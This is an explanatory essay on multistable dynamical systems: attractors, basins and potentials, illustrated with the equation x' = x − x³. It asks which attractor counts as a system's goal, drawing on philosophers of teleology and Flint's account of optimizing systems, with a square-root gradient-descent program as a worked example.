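# Systems with several attractors, and which attractor counts as the system's goal

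## Attractors, basins and systems with more than one of them

A dynamical system is anything whose state changes over time according to a fixed rule. Examples include a swinging pendulum, a fish population, the voltages in a circuit and the activity of a neural network. Many such systems settle into a state called an attractor, which they approach from all nearby states and then stay in. Some have only one attractor, like a pendulum hanging in air, which comes to rest at the bottom of its swing wherever it starts. Other systems have several, and the starting point determines which one the system reaches. *The Basins Zoo* (Wagemakers, 2025), a catalogue of such systems, gives the simple example of a tossed coin, which follows the same mechanics on every throw but lands on a face determined by the initial kick.

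Attractors matter to the theory of goals because a system that keeps returning to one state after disturbances looks much like a system that is aiming at that state. Alex Flint's account of "optimizing systems" builds on this resemblance. The comparison is easy to make when a system has one attractor, but when it has two or more, it is unclear which of them would be the goal, or whether the system has several goals, or one goal that any of them would satisfy.

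### State space and the rule of motion

To describe a system, a modeler first picks the variables that completely fix its condition. Math Insight's *The idea of a dynamical system* calls these the state variables, and calls the set of all their possible values the state space. A pendulum needs two state variables, its angle and its speed. The angle alone isn't enough, because a pendulum hanging still at the bottom and one swinging through it have the same angle but move differently afterward. The pendulum's state space is therefore two-dimensional, and each point in it specifies the pendulum's complete condition.

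The other ingredient is a rule of motion, which says how the system moves from any given state. Take a system with a single variable x, which can be any number, and the rule

x' = x − x³

where x' is the rate at which x changes. The equation describes a ball in a valley with two dips and a hump between them, x being the ball's horizontal position. At x = 0.5 the rate is 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375, so the ball moves to the right. At x = 2 the rate is 2 − 8 = −6, so it moves left, and fast.

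### The three fixed points

A fixed point is a state where the rate of change is zero, so a system placed exactly there stays there. The two-dip equation, x' = x − x³, has three fixed points, at −1, 0 and +1, because x − x³ factors into x(1 − x)(1 + x). In each interval between or beyond these points, x' keeps the same sign, which gives the direction in which x moves.

| Where the ball is | Sign of x' | Direction | Where it ends |
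|---|---|---|---|
| below −1 | positive | right | −1 |
| between −1 and 0 | negative | left | −1 |
| between 0 and +1 | positive | right | +1 |
| above +1 | negative | left | +1 |

The ball moves toward −1 and +1 from either side and away from 0 on either side, so −1 and +1 are stable and 0 is unstable. *Autonomous scalar problems*, a set of teaching notes on this same equation, distinguishes two grades of stability. A fixed point is asymptotically stable if every start close enough to it ends up there. It is stable in a weaker sense if a system that starts nearby stays nearby, whether or not it ever arrives. A ball on a flat, sticky table has only the weaker kind, because a ball pushed a centimeter away stays a centimeter away. An attracting fixed point must be asymptotically stable, as −1 and +1 are.

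Rothman (2022), in *Lecture notes for 12.006J/18.353J/2.050J, Nonlinear Dynamics*, derives a quicker test. If the rule is x' = f(x) and η is a small displacement from a fixed point, then η' is approximately η times the slope of f at that point, because the graph of f is nearly a straight line close to it. Since the displacement changes at a rate proportional to its size, it shrinks exponentially if the slope is negative and grows exponentially if the slope is positive. For the two-dip equation the slope is 1 − 3x², which is −2 at both −1 and +1, and +1 at 0. The time scale is one divided by the size of the slope, so a small displacement from either dip shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 every half unit of time, and a small displacement from the top of the hump grows by the same factor every unit.

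An unstable point has to sit between the two stable ones, because the graph of f crosses zero going down at each attractor and must come back up through zero in between. A straight-line rule such as x' = −x crosses zero only once, so it can't have two separate attractors. The cubic term bends the graph, which lets it cross zero going down a second time.

### Basins and the boundary between them

*Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation* (Schultz, Menck and colleagues, 2016) defines the basin of attraction of an attractor as the set of all states from which the system converges to it. The basin of +1 is every positive number, including 0.001 and 1,000, and the basin of −1 is every negative number. The boundary between the basins is 0. A system that starts exactly at 0 stays there, but the slightest nudge sends it into one basin or the other.

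Principia Cybernetica Web's *Attractors* compares basins to the land that rivers drain. Where a raindrop falls determines which lake it ends up in, and two drops that land a hand's width apart on either side of a watershed can end up in different lakes. Similarly, in the two-dip system, starts at 0.01 and −0.01 finish two units apart, while starts at 0.01 and 100 finish together. The ball also moves slowly near the boundary. The exact solution shows that a ball released at 0.5 takes about 2.5 units of time to reach 0.99, while one released at 0.01 takes about 6.6. Someone who watched the second ball for only the first unit or two might well mistake the hump for a resting place.

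The boundary between basins is a point in a system with one variable and typically a curve in a system with two. Many of the systems in Wagemakers's catalogue have fractal boundaries, which show fresh detail at every magnification and make outcomes harder to predict. If an observer knows the starting state only to within some error ε, the outcome in the two-dip system is in doubt only for starts within ε of zero. With starts spread evenly from −2 to 2, that is a fraction ε/2 of them, so measuring ten times more precisely cuts the doubtful fraction tenfold. Wagemakers also reproduces a two-variable system in which Grebogi and colleagues measured a boundary of dimension 1.8, between a smooth curve (dimension 1) and a solid area (dimension 2). There the doubtful fraction shrinks only as ε to the power 0.2, so the same tenfold improvement removes little more than a third of it. Prediction is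 harder still in a riddled basin, where every neighborhood of every point contains a sizable share of starts that lead to a different attractor.

A system is multistable if it has several attractors under the same rule and the same external conditions, and bistable if it has exactly two. The two-dip system is bistable. Its fixed point at 0 does not count as a third attractor, because only a start at exactly 0 ends there, and Schultz and colleagues require an attractor's basin to have positive volume. Some systems have many more attractors. For one setting of a jointed pair of rods that receives a regular kick, Wagemakers found 19 basins in the region of state space examined.

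People build coins, dice and roulette wheels to have several outcomes. In other systems, as Wagemakers points out, the extra attractors can be unintended side effects of a nonlinear rule. This difference matters in power grids, for example. *Framework for global stability analysis of dynamical systems* (2023) describes synchronized oscillation as the desirable attractor of a grid, which the grid needs to function properly. But "desirable" is a judgment by the people who run the grid and use its electricity. The equations of motion contain no term for desirability, and an unwanted attractor also satisfies the definition of an attractor.

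### The landscape, and systems that have none

The picture of a valley can be made exact. Define a height V for every position:

V(x) = x⁴/4 − x²/2

The slope of this curve is x³ − x, the rule of motion with its sign reversed, so the ball always moves downhill at a speed equal to the steepness. Physicists call V a potential. Its height is 0 at the top of the hump and −1/4 at the bottom of each dip. V changes at the rate −(x')², which is never positive, so the height can only fall until the ball reaches a fixed point. The attractors are at the bottoms of the dips, and the basin boundary is at the top of the hump between them.

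The ball has no momentum. Rodríguez-Sánchez, van Nes and Scheffer (2020), in *Climbing Escher's stairs*, suggest imagining a marble that rolls through a very viscous fluid and stops as soon as the ground is level. An ordinary marble would overshoot. Released at rest from x = 2, where V is 2, a marble with little friction has more than enough energy to cross the hump and may come to rest at −1. Its state would have to include its speed, so its state space would have two dimensions and its basins would no longer be the two halves of a line.

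The more serious limitation is that most systems with two or more variables have no landscape. A system with the rule x' = f(x, y) and y' = g(x, y) has a landscape, or potential, only if f changes with y at the same rate as g changes with x everywhere in the state space, and there is usually no reason why it should. Rodríguez-Sánchez and colleagues illustrate this with a system that settles into a repeating cycle. A marble on its landscape would have to roll downhill forever and still return to where it started, as if on the endless staircase in M. C. Escher's drawings.

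Rodríguez-Sánchez and colleagues also tried a milder case. They started with two independent copies of the two-dip equation, one for x and one for y, which together have an exact landscape with four wells. When they added an interaction between x and y near one of the wells, an exact potential no longer existed. Their approximate landscape still showed four wells, but the attractor in the disturbed corner lay slightly outside its well. Landscapes drawn for complicated systems are often approximations like this, good in some regions and misleading in others. Attractors and basins can be defined without a landscape, using only the rule of motion.

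### State, rules and external conditions

Everyday talk about a system "changing" runs together several things that have to stay apart here. Rothman's example of a loaded beam helps. Put a weight on an upright beam and, if the weight is heavy enough, the beam buckles to the left or to the right. A simple equation for this is

x' = rx − x³

in which x is the sideways bend and r stands for the load, measured so that r passes zero at the weight where buckling begins. The bend x is the current state. The form of the equation is the rule. The load r is an external condition: it affects the bend, and the bend does not affect it.

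When r is negative, the only attractor is 0, which represents a straight beam. When r is positive, 0 is unstable and there are two attractors, at plus and minus the square root of r. The two-dip equation is the case r = 1. With r = 4, the dips lie at −2 and +2.

This gives two ways to change where such a system ends up, which Beisner, Haydon and Cuddington (2003), in a review of alternative stable states in ecology, describe as moving the ball and changing the landscape. With r = 1 and the ball at +1, a push of 0.8 to the left moves the ball to 0.2, which is still in the right-hand basin, and it rolls back to +1. A push of 1.2 moves it to −0.2, and it rolls on to −1 and stays there, although the rule and the load have not changed. If r is lowered to −1 instead, a single dip at 0 replaces the two dips, and the ball rolls to 0 without being pushed.

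A system is multistable if it has more than one attractor under fixed external conditions. A room whose thermostat can be set to 18 or 22 degrees is not bistable, because it has only one resting temperature at each setting.

The line between state and external condition depends partly on the modeler. Schröder, Persson and De Roos (2005), in *Direct experimental evidence for alternative stable states*, define the environment of an ecological system as whatever influences the system without being influenced in return. They also count a factor as external if it responds to the system very slowly. Beisner's example is a fishery. If boats take fish at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of fish, fishing pressure is an external condition. If fishers respond quickly to the state of the stock, fishing pressure is a state variable, and the system consists of fish and fishers together. The same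 fishery can be modeled either way, depending on how fast a response the modeler considers quick. Since attractors are features of a particular state space with a particular rule, a claim that a system has two attractors is incomplete unless it specifies which quantities were allowed to vary.

### Other kinds of attractor

An attractor can be a single resting state, called a fixed point, or a set of states that the system keeps moving through. The pendulum of a spring-driven clock settles into a regular swing and returns to it after a small disturbance, so its attractor is the whole repeating cycle, which mathematicians call a limit cycle. A strange attractor is an intricate set of states within which the motion never repeats, although nearby states still converge on the set. In genetic switches, lakes and memory networks, the cases that matter most to the question of goals, the attractors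 are mostly fixed points.

The number of attractors a system has depends on how "attractor" is defined. Milnor (1985), in *On the Concept of Attractor*, reported that there was no agreement on the most useful definition and proposed one under which any finite union of attractors is also an attractor. By that definition the two-dip system has three attractors, which are −1, +1 and the pair together, and the pair's basin is everything except 0. Milnor calls an attractor "minimal" if it contains no smaller attractor. Zelik (2022), in *Attractors. Then and now*, surveys a branch of the subject built around the "global attractor", a bounded set that maps onto itself under the motion and draws in every bounded collection of starting states. For the two-dip equation, the global attractor is the entire interval from −1 to +1, including the hump, because a range of starting states around 0 always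 has some members that have not yet moved away from 0. In work on multistable systems, such as that of Schultz and colleagues, "attractor" generally means the minimal kind, and the two-dip system has two of those.

So a ball released at 0.3 goes to +1, and a ball released at −0.3 goes to −1. If pushed, each ball returns to its own dip unless the push carries it to the top of the hump. The same fixed rule governs both balls. If the end state is the goal, what is the goal of the two-dip system?

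## Why an attractor might be called a goal

Asking which attractor is the two-dip system's goal assumes that an attractor can be a goal. The argument that it can has three premises.

1. Goal-directed behavior reaches the same end from different starting points and by different routes, which philosophers call plasticity. It also keeps heading for that end when something disturbs it, which they call persistence.
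2. A system that converges to an attractor shows both plasticity and persistence.
3. Goal-directedness requires nothing more.

If all three hold, every system with an attractor is goal-directed and the attractor is its goal. The argument involves no beliefs, desires or plans. Leaving these out makes it useful to anyone who wants to speak of goals in cells and machines, but most critics object to the omission.

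Premise 2 holds for the two-dip system, where every ball that starts to the right of 0 ends at +1 and returns there after a small enough push. Plasticity and persistence are equivalent in a system like this because the rule of motion depends only on the present state, so a ball pushed to 0.2 moves just like one released there. If the system reaches +1 from every start in a basin, it also recovers from every push that leaves it in that basin. The dispute is mostly about premise 3.

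### From homing torpedoes to attractors

The modern argument begins with *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), in which Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow sought to discuss purpose without the old idea that a future event causes a present one. They called behavior purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the behaving object has a definite relation to another object or event. A torpedo that homes in on its target meets this definition, but a clock doesn't, even though someone built it for a purpose, because its movement leads to no final condition. They also held that purposeful behavior requires negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from the goal controls what the object does next.

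This account is narrower than the claim that attractors are goals. The pendulum of a spring-driven clock has an attractor, its regular swing, yet the clock is not purposeful. Purposeful behavior also had to be "active", meaning that the object supplies the energy, which seems to exclude a marble rolling down a bowl. And feedback doesn't guarantee that a system reaches its goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that chases a moving light, overshoots, overcorrects, and swings more and more widely until it misses. They compare it to a patient with a damaged cerebellum, whose hand shakes more violently as a glass of water nears the mouth.

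Later writers, including Gerd Sommerhoff in *Analytical Biology* (1950) and R. B. Braithwaite in *Scientific Explanation* (1953), put more weight on the pattern of behavior and less on the mechanism. Okasha (2022) recounts in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that Sommerhoff wanted one account of goal-directedness that would cover people, organisms without intentions, and inanimate systems.

The philosopher Ernest Nagel shared that aim, and in 1977 he set out three competing views. On the intentional view, goal-directedness depends on an agent's mental picture of what it wants. Nagel thought this view could not explain how a tadpole develops into a frog. On the program view, goal-directedness depends on an internal program, such as a genetic one. Nagel objected that the knee reflex is also programmed, yet nobody thinks it has a goal. He chose the system-property view, on which a system is goal-directed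 because of how its parts are organized, and plasticity and persistence are the marks of that organization. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* describes a standard example, the water content of mammalian blood, which stays near 90 percent. If an animal drinks or sweats, its kidneys change how fast they remove water from the blood, and its muscles change how fast they release water into it, until the level is back near 90 percent.

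Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, defines a goal as a far-from-equilibrium attractor of a dynamical system. On this account, plasticity, persistence, negative feedback and the concerted action of parts all follow from the attractor, as long as a disturbance doesn't push the system out of its basin. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, propose a more recent variant in which goals are transient attractors in an organism's field of sensing and moving.

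The words "far from equilibrium" mean that Heylighen rejects premise 3 as it stands. A system far from equilibrium needs a continuing supply of energy or matter to stay as it is. Earlier, in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness*, Heylighen and Cliff Joslyn similarly distinguished merely stable systems, which return to equilibrium without effort, from goal-directed ones, which have to work to hold a state that would not otherwise be an equilibrium. A marble at the bottom of a bowl stays there by itself, whereas a heated room in winter would cool down if the thermostat stopped working.

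Heylighen's condition may be too broad in some cases and too narrow in others. The vortex over a bathtub drain, which Bedau mentions in another connection, is far from equilibrium, lasts only while water flows into it, and re-forms after a light stir, but few people would say it has a goal. Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, object that the condition is too narrow. They studied Lenia, a computer simulation on a grid in which some patterns keep their shape as they travel. When they hid patches of the grid from the patterns' update rule, three of the four patterns tended to turn away from the hidden patches, and the fourth usually died on meeting them. The simulation has no obvious energy variable, so Heylighen's condition excludes all four patterns however well they recover from disturbance. Cool and colleagues would rather rank systems by the geometry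 of their attractors and basins, on a scale that also includes the ball in the bowl.

### Flint's optimizing systems

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) comes to nearly the same place from computer science. Flint wanted a definition of optimization that would fit both a program computing the square root of two and a crew building a house. An optimizing system, in the essay's definition, is one that

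- tends to evolve toward one of a set of configurations, the target configuration set,
- does so from any configuration in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and
- goes on tending toward the same target set despite perturbations.

The system has to include everything involved in building the house. Flint imagines sealing the builders in a chamber with their materials, food and blueprint. If someone removes a wall at night, the builders put it back the next day, so the contents of the chamber as a whole tend toward a finished house. Flint notes that dynamical systems theorists would call this a system with one or more attractors.

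The definition excludes a satellite in orbit, because a satellite nudged out of its orbit has no tendency to return. It also excludes a capped bottle of water. The bottle keeps its water in, but a water molecule placed outside doesn't go back, so the target set is no smaller than the basin. The definition leaves open how much smaller than the basin the target set must be, as a reader at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory complained in comments under the essay. This doesn't matter in the two-dip system, where a target of one or two points has zero length and each basin is half the number line.

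Flint also excludes billiard balls in motion, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest. This exclusion is less secure, since with friction the balls always end up at rest, whatever anyone does to them on the way, and the resting arrangements are a tiny part of the table's possible states. If "at rest, in any arrangement" can serve as a target set, the billiard table meets Flint's criteria.

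Flint proposes three measures for comparing the systems that qualify. Robustness is how many dimensions of a system one can disturb, and by how much, without changing its tendency. A ball in a valley still rolls to the bottom after a change in position or speed, but not after being turned into a cube. Adding a robot tasked with getting the ball to the bottom lets the system also handle a barrier across the slope, but creates new weak points, such as the robot's memory. Duality is how far one can separate the part that optimizes from the part it works on. This separation is easy for a robot moving a vase but not for a growing tree. Retargetability is whether a microscopic change can give the system a different target set. Altering a few memory registers makes the robot move the vase somewhere else, but no comparable change redirects a ball rolling downhill. To change the shape of a tree's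 leaves, one would have to edit the DNA in all its cells at once.

So Flint accepts what Heylighen tried to avoid. A ball in a valley is an optimizing system, if a weak one.

### The marble in the bowl

Bedau calls the difficulty the equilibrium problem. A marble in a bowl is plastic, because it reaches the bottom from any side, and persistent, because it returns when someone knocks it away, but Bedau thinks it plainly has no goal. The same is true of pendulums and many other things that settle into an equilibrium. Nagel admitted that without a further condition, the term "goal-directed" would apply to nearly every process.

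To repair the account, Nagel required that the variables governing the system be "orthogonal", or independent, so that at a given moment the value of one is compatible with any value of the others. Okasha traces this requirement to Sommerhoff. It is not obvious which variables Nagel meant, so Bedau considers the possible readings, along with further conditions a defender might add.

| Added condition | Bedau's counterexample |
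|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | A pendulum on a rubber band passes, since temperature changes its length independently of gravity |
| At least two independent forces restore the goal state | A steel pendulum above a magnet passes |
| The restoring forces are also coordinated | The kidneys and muscles fail, since each responds only to the water in the blood |
| The deflecting forces are independent of the restoring forces | Most genuine cases fail, since they work by balancing one against the other |
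| The same, leaving aside any balance that the system itself brings about | The marble passes, since shattering the bowl destroys the balance |
| The causal link between deflection and correction is not simple and direct | A sufficiently elaborate pendulum passes |

Nagel added the condition about balance in reply to criticism from the philosopher Andrew Woodfield. He illustrated it with the governor of a steam engine, a pair of spinning arms that regulates the engine's speed. When the governor is disconnected from the engine, its arms can spread to any angle at any engine speed, so the balance comes from how the machine is put together and not from laws of nature alone. Bedau replies that a marble and its bowl are also put together in a particular way. He answers the demand for complexity with a pendulum that is complicated but still has no goal. It hangs from a balloon, with an electromagnet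 powered by a distant waterfall, and the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge sets the temperature of its rubber band.

This is a strong case against Nagel, who agreed that the marble has no goal and was looking for the physical difference that explains why. It is much weaker against someone who accepts that the marble has a goal. Flint can answer the worry that the concept would then distinguish nothing by saying that systems differ in degree, since a tree that regrows from its stump is robust in many more ways than a marble is. But this replaces the question of whether a system has a goal with the question of how strongly it tends toward something, and not everyone who asked the first question will be satisfied with an answer to the second.

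Bedau thinks the marble lacks a goal because its return to the bottom has no value for anyone or anything. If an animal had a marble-and-bowl organ that helped it keep its balance, the marble would move exactly as before, but its behavior would serve a goal. If Bedau is right, studying attractors and basins alone can't settle whether a system has a goal, because two systems can have identical dynamics when only one has a goal. Bedau also objects that a malfunctioning system would count as directed to the wrong goal.

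### Optimizers and agents

A critical review posted under Flint's essay raises a different objection. The reviewer agrees that the definition describes an attractor, and adds that the clause about perturbations is redundant for the reason given above, but argues that the definition leaves out learning. An agent can steer many different worlds toward an outcome without knowing in advance which of them it is in. The two-dip system can't do this. If the whole landscape moves three units to the right, the dips lie at 2 and 4, and a ball released at 0.5 goes to 2. A capable robot with the task of bringing the ball to +1 might find a new route there, but nothing in the two-dip system does. The reviewer thinks this matters for AI safety, because a category that ignores learning groups advanced AI with pandemics and runaway global warming, which need quite different remedies.

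The review also objects that a target set only divides states into hits and misses, whereas it is more natural to give an agent graded preferences, where some outcomes are better than others by some amount. A landscape partly meets this objection. In the two-dip system, the height V falls steadily as the ball approaches a dip, so lower ground could count as "better". But most systems with two or more variables have no landscape, and the dips in the two-dip system are equally deep, so this grading favors neither.

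Dovetail, a group that works on the theory of agents, has a general answer to such worries, though it wasn't written in reply to the review. Its wiki page *Defining optimization* calls the problem "attractors as boring optimization" and accepts that attractors represent optimizers, but says the more interesting optimizers form a narrower class, agents. According to *Defining agents*, agents have world models and values, and Dovetail's *Optimization* contrasts them with a ball rolling into a valley, which isn't "trying" to do anything. In *About this wiki*, Altair asks readers to take such statements as opinion, since researchers in the field agree on very little. *A Matter of Time* (2026), a paper on the theory of agency, also separates attractors from agency, since a system can compensate for disturbances and return to an attractor that keeps it viable without any internal organization for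 anticipating what comes next.

This division seems sensible, and it limits what we can claim with premise 3. Converging to an attractor may be enough for a system to have a goal in the thin sense that a thermostat has one, but it isn't enough to make the system an agent. We can't infer from attractors that a system plans, prefers or wants anything.

### Fact or projection

Okasha asks whether statements about goals describe the world at all. Nagel and most others in the debate assumed that goal-directed processes form a real kind, like a chemical element, and that the task was to define it. Okasha gives three reasons for doubt. "Goal-directed" is not a common technical term in most of biology. The processes it covers have little in common. Knowing how a salamander regrows a leg, for example, does not help us understand how a salmon finds its native stream. And psychological experiments suggest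 that people tend from an early age to see purpose where there is none. Perhaps these processes are alike only in that they look to us like the work of someone aiming at something.

Okasha grants the realist that goal-directed processes might form a real kind if each contained an inner state that represents the end and helps to bring it about. The marble contains no such state, so anyone who defends premise 3 can't use this argument. A projection can still be useful. Biologists often treat an organism as an agent pursuing survival and reproduction, and Okasha thinks this captures something real as long as the organism's traits work together. It fails for an ant infected with the liver fluke, a parasite that makes the ant climb a blade of grass each night, where a sheep may eat it. The ant behaves as if it had two incompatible goals. A ball in the two-dip system never behaves this way, because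 the rule moves it in only one direction at any moment.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), which concerns AI systems, similarly concludes that calling a system goal-directed means reporting how well a certain formal model fits it, so the label can't be an objective measure. Whether to call an attractor a goal may depend on the observer, although the attractor itself does not. The two-dip system has attractors at −1 and +1 whether or not anyone is watching.

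Identifying goals with attractors is therefore a serious candidate for a thin notion of goal, provided its defenders accept that the marble has a goal. But the marble, the pendulum, the thermostat and the blood each have one resting condition that matters, and the definitions of plasticity and persistence apply only once someone has said which state is the goal. Okasha counts the failure to pick out "the" goal of a process among the reasons the system-property view never succeeded, and the philosopher Israel Scheffler had raised a difficulty about multiple goals long before. In the two-dip system, a push from +1 to −0.2 sends the ball to −1, so the system has failed to persist if its goal was +1, but has persisted if its goal was to reach either dip.

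## One goal, several goals, or one either-or goal

The first worked example in *The ground of optimization* is a short computer program that finds the square root of two. The program has two attractors, like the two-dip system, although Flint lists it among the systems with a single target configuration. It is a good case for asking what goal a system with two attractors has, because its arithmetic is simple enough to follow by hand.

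### The square-root program

The program searches for a number x that makes (x² − 2)² as small as possible. This quantity is never negative, and it is zero when x² = 2. The program starts from a guess, calculates the slope of the curve at that point, which is 4x(x² − 2), and moves the guess downhill by 0.001 times the slope. It repeats this until the slope is smaller than a hundred-millionth. Programmers call the method gradient descent. Each step turns the guess x into

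x(1.008 − 0.004x²)

Flint starts the program with a guess of 1. The first step gives 1.004, and the program stops at 1.41421 after about 1,300 steps. Flint notes that the program would still reach the square root of two if someone overwrote the guess halfway through, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after a change like that.

That depends on the new guess. The factor 1.008 − 0.004x² is the same for x and −x, so a negative guess moves as its positive counterpart does, with the sign reversed. A guess of −1 therefore ends at −1.414. The square of that number is also 2, but a calculator's square root key gives the positive root, 1.414.

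For small guesses, the program behaves like the ball in the two-dip landscape. The curve (x² − 2)² is the same landscape stretched, with dips at −1.414 and +1.414 and a hump at 0. Unlike the ball, which rolls, the program moves in jumps that get longer where the curve is steeper. When the guess is above 15.87, the factor is negative and the program jumps over the hump. From 18 it lands on −5.18 and then settles at −1.414. From 22 it lands on −20.4, jumps back to 13.5, and settles at +1.414.

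| Starting guess | What the program does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Halts at once, because the slope is zero |
| between 0 and 15.87 | Ends at +1.414 |
| 15.87 to 21.00 | Jumps the hump once and ends at −1.414 |
| 21.00 to 22.12 | Jumps it twice and ends at +1.414 |
| 22.12 to 22.35 | Jumps it three times and ends at −1.414 |
| 22.35 to about 22.4 | Falls in one of endlessly many further strips, which alternate between the roots |
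| above about 22.4 | Makes longer and longer jumps and never settles |

Each strip is about a fifth as wide as the one before. For negative guesses, the table is the same with every sign reversed. A guess of 23 grows past 10⁹⁰ in seven steps, and the program then crashes because the numbers are too large for it to handle. The first row also covers any guess within about a billionth of 0, because the slope there is already below the stopping threshold and the program halts. The program tests only whether the slope is close to zero, so it can stop at the top of the hump as well as at the bottom of a dip.

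### Three readings

Suppose the guess stands at 1.3 and someone overwrites it with −0.2, so that the program ends at −1.414. Has it missed its goal?

On the single-goal reading, overwriting the guess made the program fail. One attractor is the goal, presumably +1.414, and the program goes wrong if it ends at the other. On the conditional reading, the program has two goals, +1.414 and −1.414, and pursues each only from within its own basin. Overwriting the guess put the program in the other basin and so gave it a different goal, which it then reached. On the disjunctive reading, the program has one goal, "+1.414 or −1.414", which either root satisfies, so overwriting the guess did no harm.

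| New guess, replacing 1.3 | Program ends at | Single goal (+1.414) | Conditional goals | Disjunctive goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +1.414 | Recovers | Recovers | Recovers |
| −0.2 | −1.414 | Fails | Exchanges one goal for the other | Recovers |
| 0 | 0 | Fails | Has no goal | Fails |
| 30 | Nowhere | Fails | Has no goal | Fails |

The square-root program ends up in the same place on all three readings, so running it more often won't show which of them is right. The readings differ in what counts as a failure and what counts as a change of goal, and this affects how the program scores on Flint's measures of robustness and retargetability. When the guess is close to 1.414, the program can recover from a drop of at most 1.4 if the goal is +1.414 alone, but from almost any new guess between −22.4 and 22.4 if the goal is either root. On the conditional reading, changing the guess from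 0.001 to −0.001 gives the program a different goal, so it is extremely retargetable near the hump, whereas on the disjunctive reading the same change leaves the goal as it was.

Anyone who favors the single-goal reading needs a reason to prefer one attractor. The usual reasons are the size of its basin and the purpose of whoever built or selected the system. Basin size doesn't favor either root here, because the two basins are mirror images of each other. Purpose favors +1.414, since "the square root of two" normally means the positive root. But nothing in the loop treats the two roots differently, so this reason comes entirely from outside it.

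The conditional and disjunctive readings are closer to each other. A system that reaches +1.414 from some starts and −1.414 from all the others also reaches "+1.414 or −1.414" from every start, so the conditional reading implies the disjunctive one. The reverse isn't true, because a second program that runs the same loop but flips the sign of the answer before printing it would have the same disjunctive goal and the opposite conditional goals. The disjunctive reading leaves out which starts lead to which answer, so it isn't enough to predict the program's output.

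Systems theorists have a term for something in between. *Purposive (glossary)* (2025), an entry in the systems engineering reference work SEBoK, draws on Ackoff's *Towards a System of Systems Concepts* (1971) to define a "purposive" system as one with multiple goals that have some outcome in common. For the square-root program, the goals would be the two roots and the common outcome would be a number whose square is 2. This description keeps the conditional goals and explains why they belong together. However, it applies only when the goals have a common outcome, and it is easy to build a system with two attractors that have nothing in common except that the system settles in them.

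### Dips and billiard balls

Flint allows a target set to have many members, and writes that disturbing such a system "may cause it to evolve towards a different member of this set". The examples are a growing tree and a ball in a valley with several dips. If someone cuts branches off the tree, it will probably end up with a different shape, but it still grows to its full size. Flint therefore treats each of these systems as having one either-or goal, which is to reach any member of the set.

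But Flint excludes the billiard balls because a disturbance changes where they come to rest, which is also true of the ball in this valley. If "in one of the dips" is an acceptable target, it is unclear why "at rest somewhere on the table" is not.

The size of the target doesn't explain the difference. The state of 16 balls on a table without pockets can be roughly described by two numbers for each ball's position and two for its velocity, with 1,000 distinguishable values for each number. The balls are at rest when all 32 velocity numbers are zero, which is true of one state in 10⁹⁶. A ball in a valley with ten dips, described in the same way, has 10¹² possible states, ten of which are targets, or one in 10¹¹. The billiard table's target is therefore a much smaller fraction of its possible states.

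Including molecules in the state space doesn't distinguish the two cases either. In the discussion under the essay, Paul Christiano points out that when a ball slows down, its energy heats the ball and the table. There are far more ways to spread that energy among molecules than to concentrate it in a moving ball. States with the balls at rest therefore make up nearly all of a state space that includes every molecule, so they are no longer a small target. But the same argument applies to a ball that has come to rest at the bottom of a valley, so both systems have small targets only when we leave the molecules out.

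The two systems do differ in how they affect position. The valley narrows down where the ball is, from a million distinguishable places to ten. Friction on the billiard table narrows down only speeds, and the balls can stop in any arrangement. Flint seems to be thinking about arrangements, and the table has no target arrangement. The tree's growth narrows down its size but leaves the pattern of its branches fairly open, and Flint counts it as an optimizing system because of its size. By the same reasoning, the billiard table should count because of the balls' speeds, and Flint conceded that it does in that sense when a commenter pressed the point.

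The valley and the billiard table also differ in stability. Each dip in the valley is an attractor by itself. A resting billiard ball nudged a centimeter to the left stays there, like the ball on the sticky table, so the resting arrangements attract the system only as a group. The conditional reading therefore can't apply to the billiard table, because no resting arrangement has its own basin in which the system could pursue it. Requiring every member of a target set to be an attractor would exclude the billiard table and keep the valley, but it would also exclude the tree. A full-grown tree that loses a branch doesn't grow back into its old shape, so no particular shape attracts it.

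### What an "or" costs

If a target set can have any number of members, we can apparently give any system a goal by defining its target as all the states it ends up in, and then having a goal would mean nothing. *Defining optimization* describes an extreme version of this objection, in which every process was optimizing for its exact outcome. It compares this to the argument that any series of choices maximizes some utility function (a way of scoring outcomes). Dovetail doesn't consider the objection serious, but expects a good definition to explain what is wrong with it.

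A commenter named ESRogs put the objection to Flint, who replied that most systems have no tendency toward any small set of states, because a disturbance sends them in a different direction. ESRogs answered that the target could include all the directions they might go. Flint's reply therefore works only if "small" has a definite meaning.

One way to give it a definite meaning, suggested by another commenter, Thomas Kwa, is to count in bits. Reaching a target that covers a fraction p of the state space is worth log₂(1/p) bits, the number of times the space must be halved to get down to the target's size. A target that covers 1/1024 of the space is worth 10 bits. A disjunctive target made up of two such targets covers 1/512 and is worth 9 bits, one made up of four is worth 8, and one made up of all 1,024 covers the whole space and is worth 0. A goal can therefore include any number of end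 states, but each doubling of their number lowers its value by one bit.

This settles the simplest cases. Richard Ngo, also in the comments, imagines a universe containing only a box with a rock in it. If someone moves the rock out of the box, it stays outside. Every position is an end state, so the target set is the whole state space and the rock scores zero. Flint accepts this answer.

The count is less useful for choosing among the readings. The square-root program stops within about 0.0000000006 of a root, and the guesses from which it reaches one cover a range 44.8 wide. Compared with that whole range, +1.414 alone is worth about 35 bits and the pair of roots about 34, so the single goal scores one bit higher. But Flint's definition compares a target with its own basin, and only half of the range leads to +1.414. Compared with that half, +1.414 is worth 34 bits, the same as the pair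 compared with the whole range. Adding a second target with "or" therefore doesn't lower the count if the second target's basin is as large as the first's.

When the basins are unequal, the value of the combined target falls between the values of its members. Suppose two targets each cover 1/1024 of the state space, and the first has a basin covering half of the space while the second has a basin covering 1/64. Measured against its own basin, the first target is worth 9 bits and the second 4. Together they are worth about 8. Adding a target that few starting states lead to therefore lowers the goal's value below that of the better target alone. This gives some reason to leave minor attractors out of an either-or goal. The reason is stronger for smaller basins, but it doesn't supply a cutoff.

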